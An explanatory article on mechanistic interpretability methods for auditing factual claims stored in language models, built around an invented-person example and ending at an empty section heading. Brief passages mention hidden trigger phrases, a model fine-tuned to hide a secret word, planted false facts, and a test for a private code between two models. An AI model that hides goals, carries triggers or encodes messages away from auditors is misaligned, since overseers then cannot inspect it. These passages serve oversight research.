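# Mechanistic interpretability for auditing factual claims inside language models

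## What a stored claim is and what an audit must establish

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that explains what a neural network does by examining the numbers it computes between input and output and the learned parameters, or weights, that determine those numbers. Much of this research concerns language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding assistants. Training adjusts a language model's weights until it predicts the next piece of text well across a very large body of documents. In the process, the model learns to reproduce many statements about the world, such as which city is a country's capital or where a politician went to school. Some of those statements are wrong, some are out of date, and some contradict each other because the documents did.

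An auditor starts with one factual claim and tries to establish whether the model stores it, which parts of the network store it, how it gets into the answer and which documents the model learned it from. Safety is one reason to do this. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) lists hallucination (fluent but false output), jailbreaks, bias and privacy leakage as the safety concerns that interpretation researchers commonly study.

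In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) generated two biographies of an invented man, Niels Cavalli, and trained language models on both. In both, he was born on January 19, 1942, grew up in Actm and works for Ivlpfv International in Palo Alto. In one he studied economics at the University of Ukopnwm, and in the other he studied finance at the University of Ohfgrgr. The researchers built names such as Ukopnwm from random characters and discarded any that occurred in a large web corpus, so whatever a model produces about Cavalli's education should come from these biographies, which are part of a dataset named SynWikiBio. They then gave the model the prompt "Niels Cavalli studies at University of" and examined its continuation.

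### From the prompt to a probability

The prompt enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up each token in a table and retrieves a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model that Pham and colleagues used alongside three newer ones, the list has 1,600 entries. From then on the model keeps one running vector at each token position, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) puts the update in one line:

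$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a$ is what the layer's attention heads add and $f$ is what its MLP layer adds. Each layer adds to the stream rather than overwriting it, though a later layer can add a vector that cancels an earlier one. This architecture is called the transformer, and nearly every method for auditing claims relies on its additive structure.

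An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write its output at position $i$ as

$$\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

where $x$ is the residual stream as it enters the layer and $d_h$ is the size of the head. The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ add up to one and fix where the head looks. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ fix what it copies from there. An MLP layer, by contrast, transforms the vector at one position without looking at other positions. Each of its neurons responds to some pattern in that vector and, when it responds, adds a fixed vector of its own, scaled by the strength of the response. The arrangement resembles looking up an entry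 by its key, which makes MLP layers an obvious place to search for facts.

An attention head can use information from earlier positions but not from later ones. "University" comes after "Cavalli" in the prompt, so the question can't yet be determined at the position of "Cavalli". *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), a study of hidden trigger phrases, notes that only the last position has access to the whole prompt and that the prediction comes from there. In the example, that position is the word "of". Attention heads have to move Cavalli's name, or whatever the model has already retrieved about him, to that position before the model can name his university.

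After the last layer (GPT-2 XL has 48), the model multiplies the vector at "of" by an unembedding matrix to get a logit, or raw score, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Suppose the logit of "Uk", the first token of Ukopnwm, is 0.4 higher than that of "Oh", the first token of Ohfgrgr, and all other tokens have negligible probability. The probabilities of "Uk" and "Oh" are then about 60% and 40%. If the difference is 3, they are about 95% and 5%.

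Because each component adds to the same stream and the unembedding step is linear, the logit of "Uk" is a sum of the components' contributions. GPT-2 XL has 25 heads in each of its 48 layers, so the sum has 1,200 terms from heads, 48 from MLP layers and one from the initial embedding, if one ignores bias terms and treats the model's rescaling of the vector as a constant. An auditor can compute how much each component directly raised or lowered the logits of "Uk" and "Oh". This calculation does not capture indirect effects, and a head in layer 10 may matter mainly because a head in layer 40 uses its output.

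Pham and colleagues gave every university a different first token, so they could compare the two biographies using just two logits. Real names don't always start with different tokens, so for real facts the researchers compared whole generated names.

### Stored claims, and why one answer does not settle the matter

A stored claim is a statement about the world that a model can produce from its weights alone, when the prompt does not contain it. Researchers more often call this "parametric knowledge", but "claim" is safer because knowledge must be true and models reproduce many falsehoods. Since the definition concerns what a model can produce, a stored claim is a disposition of the model, and one answer is a single observation of it.

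That observation can easily miss a claim. With the 95-to-5 split above, a program that always picks the most probable token will answer Ukopnwm every time, and the auditor will never see Ohfgrgr. Many systems instead draw the next token at random according to the probabilities, but ten draws will still miss the rarer answer about 60% of the time. Someone with access to the weights can read the probabilities directly.

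A single answer can also suggest that a model stores a claim when it doesn't. The model must put some token after "University of", whether or not it stores anything about Cavalli. SynWikiBio has 25 universities, so a model that had learned only the list would still name any given one about once in 25 tries. Word association can look more like recall than guessing does. The survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) reports Kang and Choi's 2023 finding that models tend to prefer words that often occur together in training over the correct answer.

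The wording of the prompt can also affect the result. The training biographies follow templates, one of which reads "Their journey into academia led them to", and a model may complete that sentence because it has memorized the string. Pham and colleagues therefore also tried plainer wordings, such as "studied at" and "graduated from". In GPT-2 XL, the absolute difference between the probabilities of the two competing first tokens averaged 0.27 when the prompt came from the training text and about 0.36 under two rewordings, even though the weights and the people were the same. The signed differences all averaged close to zero, so neither set of biographies had a clear advantage across the dataset.

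Xu and colleagues collect earlier measurements of the same weakness. Elazar and colleagues found in 2021 that BERT and two related models gave consistent answers to paraphrased queries only 50 to 60% of the time. In 2023, Zhao and colleagues reworded commonsense questions and found that GPT-4 was inconsistent on 13% of them. Alpaca-30B, asked whether an answer it had just given was correct, confirmed it in about half of cases. Qi and colleagues found that the facts a model reproduces depend heavily on the language of the question, and that larger models were no more consistent across languages. All of these models date from 2023 or before, so the results should not be used to estimate current error rates, but they do establish that an audit has to vary the question.

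A harder case arises when the model never gives the answer but still contains some trace of it. Xu and colleagues report that Li and colleagues (2023) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off a model's activations, and found a 40% gap between the probe's accuracy and that of the model's own answers. Xu and colleagues take this to mean that the model stores correct knowledge but fails to express it. Under the definition above, that conclusion also requires a prompt that elicits the claim. But auditors cannot try every prompt, so in practice they cannot clearly distinguish a claim that the model cannot produce from one that nobody has yet elicited.

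### Where the two sides of a contradiction sit

Xu and colleagues sort contradictions by where the two conflicting claims are found. In a context-memory conflict, the prompt contradicts the weights, as when a user pastes in a page saying that Cavalli attended a third university. In an inter-context conflict, both claims are in the prompt, as when a search tool returns an old page and its correction. In an intra-memory conflict, both claims are stored in the weights and neither is in the prompt, as with Cavalli after the model has trained on two conflicting biographies.

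*Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026), a benchmark for agents that consult both saved memories and written skills, still uses the scheme and classifies conflicts between those two sources as inter-context. This classification is right, but the terms can be confusing because an agent's "memory" is a store outside the model, whereas the "memory" in "intra-memory" means the weights. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), another survey, adds disagreement between models, which Cohen and colleagues used in 2023 to have one model check another. Such disagreement is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't show which model is wrong.

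The survey by Xu and colleagues defines intra-memory conflict by behavior, as a model giving different answers to questions that mean the same thing. This definition suits anyone who can only query a model, but an auditor needs to know what the weights hold. The behavioral test can indicate a conflict where none is stored, because a model that holds nothing about Cavalli may name a different university each time through random sampling. It can also miss a conflict, because a model trained on both biographies may name Ukopnwm under every wording anyone tries. A stricter definition, which requires the weights to hold two incompatible claims about the same subject, avoids both errors but is much harder to verify.

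The choice of definition also changes what counts as a cause. Xu and colleagues name three causes: errors and contradictions in the training corpus, which they regard as the fundamental one; random sampling; and knowledge editing, which rewrites a few weights to change a single fact and can leave the old version retrievable through other phrasings. Under the stricter definition, sampling is not a cause, because it can reveal a conflict or produce the appearance of one but cannot add a second claim to the weights.

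### Five questions for an audit

Suppose an auditor has the weights of a model trained on the Cavalli biographies and wants to explain its answer "Ukopnwm". The auditor needs to find out five separate things.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it for Cavalli |
|---|---|
| Does the model hold the claim? | "Uk" gets a high probability under many wordings that leave the university out, and no comparable probability for people whom the training data never mention |
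| Which components carry it? | A list of layers, heads or neurons whose activations tell Ukopnwm from Ohfgrgr |
| Do those components cause the output? | A change to them, with everything else left alone, moves the answer from one university to the other |
| Which documents taught it? | The Ukopnwm biography stands out among the training documents, and a model trained without it answers differently |
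| How far does the finding extend? | The same result for other wordings, other people and other kinds of claim |

Researchers have built different tools for these questions. Lee and colleagues, for instance, treat training data attribution, probing internal vectors and perturbing components as distinct families of methods. The Cavalli biographies show how an audit can go wrong when a good answer to one question is treated as an answer to another.

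A head's activation may differ sharply between the two biographies because the head carries the university, or because it distinguishes economics from finance, since the biographies also differ in the subject Cavalli studied. Even if the head carries the university, later layers may not use that information. To establish whether the answer depends on the head, the auditor must intervene on it, and even a successful intervention shows this only for the prompt on which it was run. A head that affects the answer after "studies at University of" may have no effect when the question is who attended Ukopnwm.

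Tracing a claim to training documents raises a similar difficulty. One family of attribution methods compares the internal vector of each training example with that of the output and ranks the examples by similarity. Lee and colleagues note that this finds related data but does not show that the data caused the output. Cavalli's two biographies share most of their wording, so both would probably rank high for either answer, including the one that trained the model to say the opposite. Many developers also keep their training data closed, which leaves an outside auditor with no documents to rank.

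### Holding a claim and its being true

An auditor with good answers to all five questions would still not know whether Cavalli went to Ukopnwm. Pham and colleagues label that biography "ground truth" and the other one "conflict", but Cavalli is fictional and they chose the labels for the experiment. If they had swapped the labels and trained on the same two texts, the weights and everything an auditor could measure in them would have been the same.

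The same is true of real facts. Xu and colleagues trace context-memory conflicts, in which the prompt contradicts the weights, to two main causes. Either the world has changed since training and the prompt is right, or someone has put misinformation in the prompt and the weights are right. The conflict looks alike in both cases, so detecting it doesn't show which source is correct. Even probes trained to detect truthfulness depend on an outside standard, because researchers train them on benchmarks whose answers people have already marked true or false.

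An auditor therefore needs an outside reference to establish whether a claim is true. For a real graduate, this could be the university's register, and the auditor would have to check dates as well as names. In the example prompt, "studies at" is probably out of date whichever university follows it, because Cavalli was born in 1942 and has a job in Palo Alto in both biographies.

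## Reading a model's answer at each layer, 2020 to 2026

GPT-2 XL's answer to the Cavalli prompt doesn't show an auditor at which of the 48 layers "Uk" (for Ukopnwm) overtook "Oh" (for Ohfgrgr). Since 2020, researchers have developed several tools that read the residual stream partway through the model. The early ones return a ranked list of tokens, while some from 2025 and 2026 return sentences or paragraphs. These tools help show where a claim becomes visible, though the model may not go on to use it.

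### The logit lens

A researcher who writes under the name nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. The method skips the remaining layers and applies the model's own final output step to an intermediate vector. The auditor runs the prompt and saves the residual stream at layer $l$, at the position of interest. Next comes the normalization that the model normally applies after its last layer, which brings the vector to a standard scale. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ and softmax then turn the result into probabilities, just as they do at the output:

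$$p_l = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(h^{l})\,W_U\big)$$

The model's real output follows the same formula, except that by then the vector includes everything that layers $l+1$ to $L$ have added:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\mathrm{Norm}\Big(h^{l} + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L} F^{k}\Big)W_U\Big)$$

Here $F^k$ is the combined output of the attention heads and the MLP layer in layer $k$. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) points out that the logit lens amounts to setting all these later updates to zero. The logit lens needs no training and works at any layer and position of a model whose weights the auditor has.

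This shortcut works reasonably well for GPT-2, where nostalgebraist found that the distributions approach the final answer fairly steadily from layer to layer. There is some reason to expect this, because each layer only adds to the residual stream and can leave most of the vector's coordinates with the same meaning. But training doesn't require layers to preserve these meanings. A model could store Cavalli's university at layer 30 in a form that only layer 40 can decode, and the lens would not show it until then.

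What the lens shows also depends on the position where it is applied. At "Cavalli", it shows the model's predictions for the next word, such as "studies" or "was". Even if the model has already retrieved the university at that position, there is no reason for the university's name to rank high, because it isn't the next word.

Other models have proved harder to read than GPT-2. On a sample passage, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often the input token itself in more than half of the layers. On the Cavalli prompt, a lens with this problem would return "of" at layer after layer. Pham and colleagues also regard the lens as less reliable in early layers. When they ranked attention heads by their contribution to the conflicting answers, a few of the top heads in Llama-3.2-1B and OPT-2.7B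 were in layer 0. They call for more experiments to verify what those heads contribute.

The lens's predictions can be skewed even when they look plausible. Belrose and colleagues averaged them over a large sample of text and compared the result with the average of the model's real predictions. A lens with less information than the final layer could still get this average right, but in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions. A gap of 4 bits means that the lens underestimates the probabilities of the tokens the model predicts by a geometric average factor of about 16. By comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different sizes, differ by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

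In an audit, a lens that is generally biased toward "Oh" could therefore rank Ohfgrgr first at layer 30 for reasons unrelated to Cavalli. Running the same lens on prompts about other people would reveal this bias.

### Crediting a component with a change in probability

If an auditor applies the lens before and after a component, the difference gives a simple measure of what that component did. Pham and colleagues read the residual stream at three points in each layer: on entry, after the attention heads have added their output, and after the MLP layer has added its own. They define the contributions to a token $t$ as the changes in its probability:

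$$\mathrm{contrib}^{l}_{\mathrm{attn}}(t) = P^{l}_{\mathrm{mid}}(t) - P^{l}_{\mathrm{pre}}(t), \qquad \mathrm{contrib}^{l}_{\mathrm{mlp}}(t) = P^{l}_{\mathrm{post}}(t) - P^{l}_{\mathrm{mid}}(t)$$

They calculated these contributions for the first tokens of both conflicting answers. As a control, they averaged the contributions to the five most probable other tokens. This helps distinguish a layer that favors the biographies' answers from one that strengthens every leading candidate.

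A small example shows how the measure can mislead. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, and the lens gives them logits of 2, 1 and 0 at one layer and 3, 2.8 and 0 at the last layer. Raising $e$ to the earlier logits gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add to 11.11, so the first token's probability at that layer is 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.665.

| Token | Logit, earlier layer | Probability | Logit, last layer | Probability |
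|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Uk" | 2 | 0.665 | 3 | 0.535 |
| "Oh" | 1 | 0.245 | 2.8 | 0.438 |
| Any other | 0 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.027 |

The layers in between raised the logit of "Uk" by 1, yet its probability fell by 0.13 because the logit of "Oh" rose by more. If a single component had raised both logits by these amounts, the formula would assign it a negative contribution to "Uk". An auditor looking for the components that support Ukopnwm might then discard one that does.

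The result also depends on the order of the components. Suppose one component adds 1 to the logit of "Uk" and another adds 1.8 to the logit of "Oh". If the "Uk" component comes first, it raises the probability of "Uk" from 0.665 to 0.844, a contribution of about 0.18. If it comes second, it raises the probability from 0.298 to 0.535, a contribution of about 0.24, even though it adds the same amount to the logit.

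Measuring contributions in logits avoids both problems, and Pham and colleagues did this for individual attention heads. The components' direct contributions added up to the real logits to within 0.0001. But logits have no fixed zero, so adding 1 to all three in the example would leave every probability unchanged. The gain of 1 for "Uk" therefore means little for the outcome until the auditor knows how the logit for "Oh" changed. The lead of "Uk" over "Oh" shrank from 1 to 0.2, which shows that the layers pushed the choice toward "Oh". The contribution to "Uk" alone is more useful for finding the components that support it.

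Both measures follow a single token, which is enough for the invented universities but not for every real one. New York University and the New School both begin with "New", so the lens can't separate them at that position. The auditor could add "New" to the prompt and read the next position, though the prompt would then contain part of the answer.

### Fitting a correction to each layer

Belrose and colleagues developed the tuned lens to deal with the unreliability and bias of the logit lens. It adjusts the intermediate vector before applying the model's output step:

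$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h^{l}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(A_l h^{l} + b_l)\,W_U\big)$$

The vector $b_l$ approximates what the later layers add on average, which the logit lens sets to zero. The matrix $A_l$ converts the coordinates of layer $l$ to those of the last layer. The coordinates change with depth, sometimes abruptly. In Pythia 12B, two dimensions with extreme values appear at layer 4 and dominate the statistics of the vectors from that layer on. For GPT-2 XL, each $A_l$ would have 1,600 × 1,600 entries, or about 2.6 million.

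Belrose and colleagues fitted $A_l$ and $b_l$ by running the model on ordinary text and bringing the lens's predictions as close as possible to the model's final predictions. The target was the model's output, whether or not it was correct, so the fitting does not train the lens to correct the model's factual errors. Fitting a full set of corrections took less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs. The tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens in every model family they tested, with models of up to 20 billion parameters.

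A lens fitted to LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, almost as well as a lens fitted directly to Vicuna. An auditor might therefore be able to reuse one lens as a developer fine-tunes the model.

Belrose and colleagues also used the tuned lens to estimate the layer after which the model's top choice stops changing. They compared this depth with the point in training at which Pythia 12B had settled on the same answer. Across 11 multiple-choice tasks, answers learned later in training tended to settle in later layers, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.66. So if "Uk" becomes the top choice only near the end of the network, the model may have learned the fact late, and an auditor shouldn't treat this as a sign of conflict without comparing other facts.

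Fitting creates a new risk that the correction will learn to predict the answer from information in the vector that the model doesn't use. To test this, Belrose and colleagues found the directions in the residual stream that most affected the lens's output. They then replaced the vector's value along each direction with its average and ran the rest of the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions that mattered more to the lens also mattered more to the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction strongly influenced the lens but not the model. This is good evidence that the lens generally relies on information the model uses. But the test averaged over a large sample of ordinary text, so it can't show that this holds for the direction that encodes a single fact, such as one man's university.

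The Jacobian lens starts from the model's sensitivity to changes. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. In this case, each entry gives the change in one number of the final vector when one number of the layer-$l$ vector changes slightly. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, describe the lens as a fitted linear map $J_l$ that approximates this table. The map carries an activation into the final layer's coordinates, and the model's own normalization and unembedding matrix do the rest:

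$$\mathrm{JacobianLens}_l(h^{l}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(J_l h^{l})\,W_U\big), \qquad J_l \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h^{L}}{\partial h^{l}}\right]$$

The expectation is an average over texts. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026) summarizes the result as an activation's average causal effect on eventual outputs across many contexts. This average picks out concepts the model is ready to put into words, though not necessarily as the next word. *J-Space*, a tutorial on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, includes a small reproduction on an open model.

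Suppose the residual stream contains a trace of Cavalli's birthplace, and people from that town usually attended Ukopnwm, but no later layer uses the trace. The tuned lens could still use it to predict "Uk", because the trace helps the lens match the model's output. The derivative of the output with respect to that trace would be zero, so the Jacobian lens should leave it out.

The averaging may be a drawback in factual work, however. If the model retrieves Cavalli's university through a neuron that responds to hardly anyone else, that neuron will have almost no effect on an average over unrelated texts. The lens could then miss the step that links his name to the university.

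Sutradhar and Roger used the Jacobian lens to count words such as "false" and "mistaken" in the middle layers while models repeated planted falsehoods. They had to include Chinese words because Qwen, the model they studied, tends to use them. All three lenses return only tokens, so a high rank for "false" at some layer doesn't show which statement the model treats as false. Similarly, high scores for "Cavalli", "finance" and "Oh" would fit a man who studied finance at Ohfgrgr, taught it there or turned down a place.

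### Asking a second model to describe the activations

A claim relates a subject to something else, which usually takes a phrase or a sentence to express. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) therefore trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in English. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the standard training recipe combines question-and-answer conversations, yes-or-no classification tasks and predicting the text before or after a run of activations.

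Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on tasks far from their training data. In one test, a model had been fine-tuned to play Taboo by leading the user to the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle read the model's activations and identified both the aim of the game and the secret word. This resembles a search for a stored claim, because the model had learned the word in training. Karvonen and colleagues also found that adding more varied training data consistently improved the oracles.

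Even a correct answer is hard to interpret. *Building Better Activation Oracles* warns of text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from an activation and answers from the reconstruction. Suppose an auditor takes the activation at "of" and asks the oracle where the person studied. The oracle might recover "Niels Cavalli studies at University of" and complete the sentence from its own weights. An oracle built from a copy of the audited model has learned the same biographies, so it could answer "Ukopnwm" even if the activation contained only the wording of the prompt. The answer would still suggest that the audited model stores the claim, but it wouldn't help the auditor find where.

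The same paper describes attempts to improve the oracles with better conversational data, text generated by the audited model, activations from several layers and positions, and a stronger injected signal. According to the paper, the largest gains will probably come from a better version of the text-prediction exercise.

Oracles also give wrong answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained several oracles for Claude Opus 4.6 and found that simple rewordings of a question shifted the oracles' scores by 10% in either direction. Asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave the confident but wrong answer that users had chosen a brand name because it was easy to remember. The researchers think their single, narrow set of training questions probably made both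 problems worse.

The question itself can also cue the oracle. An oracle asked whether Cavalli attended Ukopnwm may say yes because the name is in the question and sounds like an answer.

### Describing an activation without a question

A natural language autoencoder, the main subject of the paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, needs no question. It consists of two models that start as copies of the audited one. The first, the verbalizer, receives a single activation in place of a word and writes a description of a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training reduces the average squared error between the original activation $h$ and its reconstruction from the description $z$:

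$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\big\rVert^2, \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h)$$

where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to good reconstructions, so the researchers don't need to know what an activation contains. Nothing in this objective requires readable English. In early experiments, some runs drifted into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and readable descriptions persisted through the later training.

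They measured reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average activation and 1 if its reconstructions are perfect. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. One person's university probably accounts for very little of the variance in an activation, so even a high score wouldn't guarantee that the description mentions it.

In five tests, the researchers checked whether the description revealed something they already knew the activation should contain, such as a user's occupation. Results improved during training, though the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's score on the classification test rose only from 83% to 86%. The researchers also checked whether the verbalizer and reconstructor had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse,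 which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information. The descriptions also agreed well with the output of sparse autoencoders, an older tool that breaks an activation into a small number of learned features. Anthropic later used the method in its pre-release review of Claude Opus 4.6.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted errors by having Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, extract checkable claims from the descriptions and compare them with the text the audited model had been reading. They report false claims "at a substantial rate", which further training did not lower. Broad themes were right more often than names or quotations. For a passage about Korean historical records, the description named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage never mentioned.

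This pattern is a serious problem for factual audits. The theme is that Cavalli went to university, but an auditor needs to know which university, and an invented name would look as plausible as the real one.

A claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighboring positions. Deleting a true claim from a description also tends to damage the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference is too noisy to settle individual cases. Both results come from claims about a text that the researchers could consult. They had no comparable record of what the model had retrieved from its weights, so the reliability of descriptions of stored claims remains unknown.

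The verbalizer also shares a weakness with an oracle built from the audited model. Because it starts with that model's weights, its answers could mix information stored in those weights with information from the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it might describe structure that is not in the activation. The lenses apply only a linear map and a fixed output step, so they are much less able to produce an answer that the activation doesn't support.

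### Whether the model uses what the auditor reads

Belrose and colleagues found that a model's output can be less accurate than the answer read from an earlier layer. They gave models worked examples with wrong labels, followed by a new question, and used the tuned lens to read the prediction at each layer. In BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, accuracy peaked at about 0.40 to 0.45 in an early layer, then fell to chance at the output as later layers overrode the better answers. An audit that reported only the early reading would have misdescribed the models' outputs.

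Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the link in the other direction by changing a description and watching the output. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the model usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, changed related words such as "carrot", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation.

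When the intervention was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The intervention succeeded about half the time, and some of the other completions were odd or incoherent. This result shows that the description reflected something that influences the rhyme.

Replacing the activation outright with the one reconstructed from the mouse version did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in the older Claude Haiku 3.5, where the autoencoder was trained at the layer in which earlier work had located the planning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan in Opus 4.6 may act mainly at a different layer or be spread over several positions, or that the reconstruction may have been too imprecise.

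## Finding responsible components by intervention, 2021 to 2026

A lens may rank "Uk" first at layer 30 of GPT-2 XL, but it can't show whether the answer depends on the activations it decodes there. To test this, researchers change activations inside the model and measure how the output responds. Because there are many components to test, it helps to narrow the search, and for facts most researchers started with the MLP layers.

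### Key-value memories

An MLP layer consists of two matrices with a simple nonlinear function $f$ between them. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, treated the first matrix as a set of keys and the second as a set of values:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i\, v_i, \qquad m_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$$

Here $k_i$ is the pattern that neuron $i$ responds to, $m_i$ is how strongly it responds to the incoming vector $x$, and $v_i$ is the vector it adds to the residual stream. A model could store Cavalli's university in a neuron whose key $k_i$ matches his name and whose value $v_i$ raises the logit of "Uk".

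To see what real keys match, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They collected the 25 sentence openings from the training data that produced the largest coefficients for each neuron. Graduate students then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. The patterns in the lower nine layers were mostly surface patterns, such as ending with the word "substitutes". Those in the higher layers were more often topics, such as television shows.

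The values gave weaker results. Geva and colleagues applied the model's output step to each value vector, much as the logit lens does to the residual stream. They compared the top token with the word that followed the neuron's best-matching sentence opening. The two almost never agreed in the lower ten layers. Agreement rose to about 3.5% in the upper layers, far above chance (0.0004%) but still low.

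Single neurons also rarely determined a layer's output. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from the top token of every one of its values. An auditor therefore shouldn't expect to find one neuron for each fact. Researchers still use the key-value view, though, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) defends it as an alternative to sparse autoencoders.

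### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind individual facts. They used BERT, a model that fills in blanks, in a version with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each. Given a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is __", they scored each neuron by moving its activation from zero to its normal value $\bar{w}$ and adding up how the probability $P$ of "Dublin" responded along the way:

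$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \bar{w}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

Under this definition, the score equals how much the probability of "Dublin" would fall if the neuron's activation were zero. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps.

A neuron can score highly because it handles grammar or vocabulary. To filter out such neurons, Dai and colleagues wrote each fact as several different prompts and kept only the neurons that scored highly on most of them. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, partly because they adjusted the cutoff for each relation until the average fell between two and five. Two facts with the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts with different relations shared 0.09.

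Setting a fact's neurons to zero reduced the probability of the correct answer by an average of 29% of its original value, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. When Dai and colleagues chose neurons by the size of their activation, the same interventions changed the probability by less than 2%. The selected neurons therefore affect the answer, but most of the probability remained without them, so they can't be the only place where BERT stores the fact. Some of the neurons shared between capitals may respond to the relation rather than to Ireland.

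Dai and colleagues examined only the position of the blank, where BERT predicts the answer, and most of the neurons they identified were in the top layers. Before those layers, the model may have retrieved the fact at another position and moved it to the blank.

### Causal tracing

To search every position, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing. It uses three runs of the model. For the Cavalli prompt, they would be:

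1. **Clean run.** The model receives "Niels Cavalli studies at University of", and the auditor saves all its activations.
2. **Corrupted run.** The auditor adds random noise to the embeddings of the tokens in "Niels Cavalli", which makes it hard for the model to tell whom the prompt is about. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings.
3. **Corrupted run with restoration.** The auditor repeats the corrupted run but replaces the residual stream at one layer and position with the vector from the clean run. Everything after that point runs normally.

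If the third run brings "Uk" back, the restored vector carried enough information about Cavalli to recover the answer. Meng and colleagues define the total effect as the difference in the answer's probability between the first two runs, and the indirect effect of a vector as the gain in that probability from restoring it.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" (2022) traced 1,000 facts through GPT-2 XL by adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, then restoring individual activations to their original values. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. Restoring only MLP outputs at this token recovered up to 6.6 points, depending on the layer, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

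Restoring vectors in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had a large effect, and attention contributed more than the MLP layers there. The large effect at this late site was expected, since the model computes its prediction from that position. The early site at the end of the subject's name was a new discovery. The prompt specifies what is being asked only after "Cavalli", so anything the model retrieves at that name must be useful for a range of possible questions about him.

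Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers recognize the subject and add its memorized properties to the residual stream, and that attention heads in later layers then copy this information to the last position. To test the role of the MLP layers, they restored a clean vector at the end of the subject's name while holding the later MLP outputs at that position in their corrupted state. Restoring the vector at the lowest layers now had little effect, while restoring it at higher layers still worked. They saw no such difference when they held the attention outputs fixed instead. This suggests that a clean vector from a low layer helps mainly because the middle MLP layers then process it.

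### Editing a fact with a rank-one change

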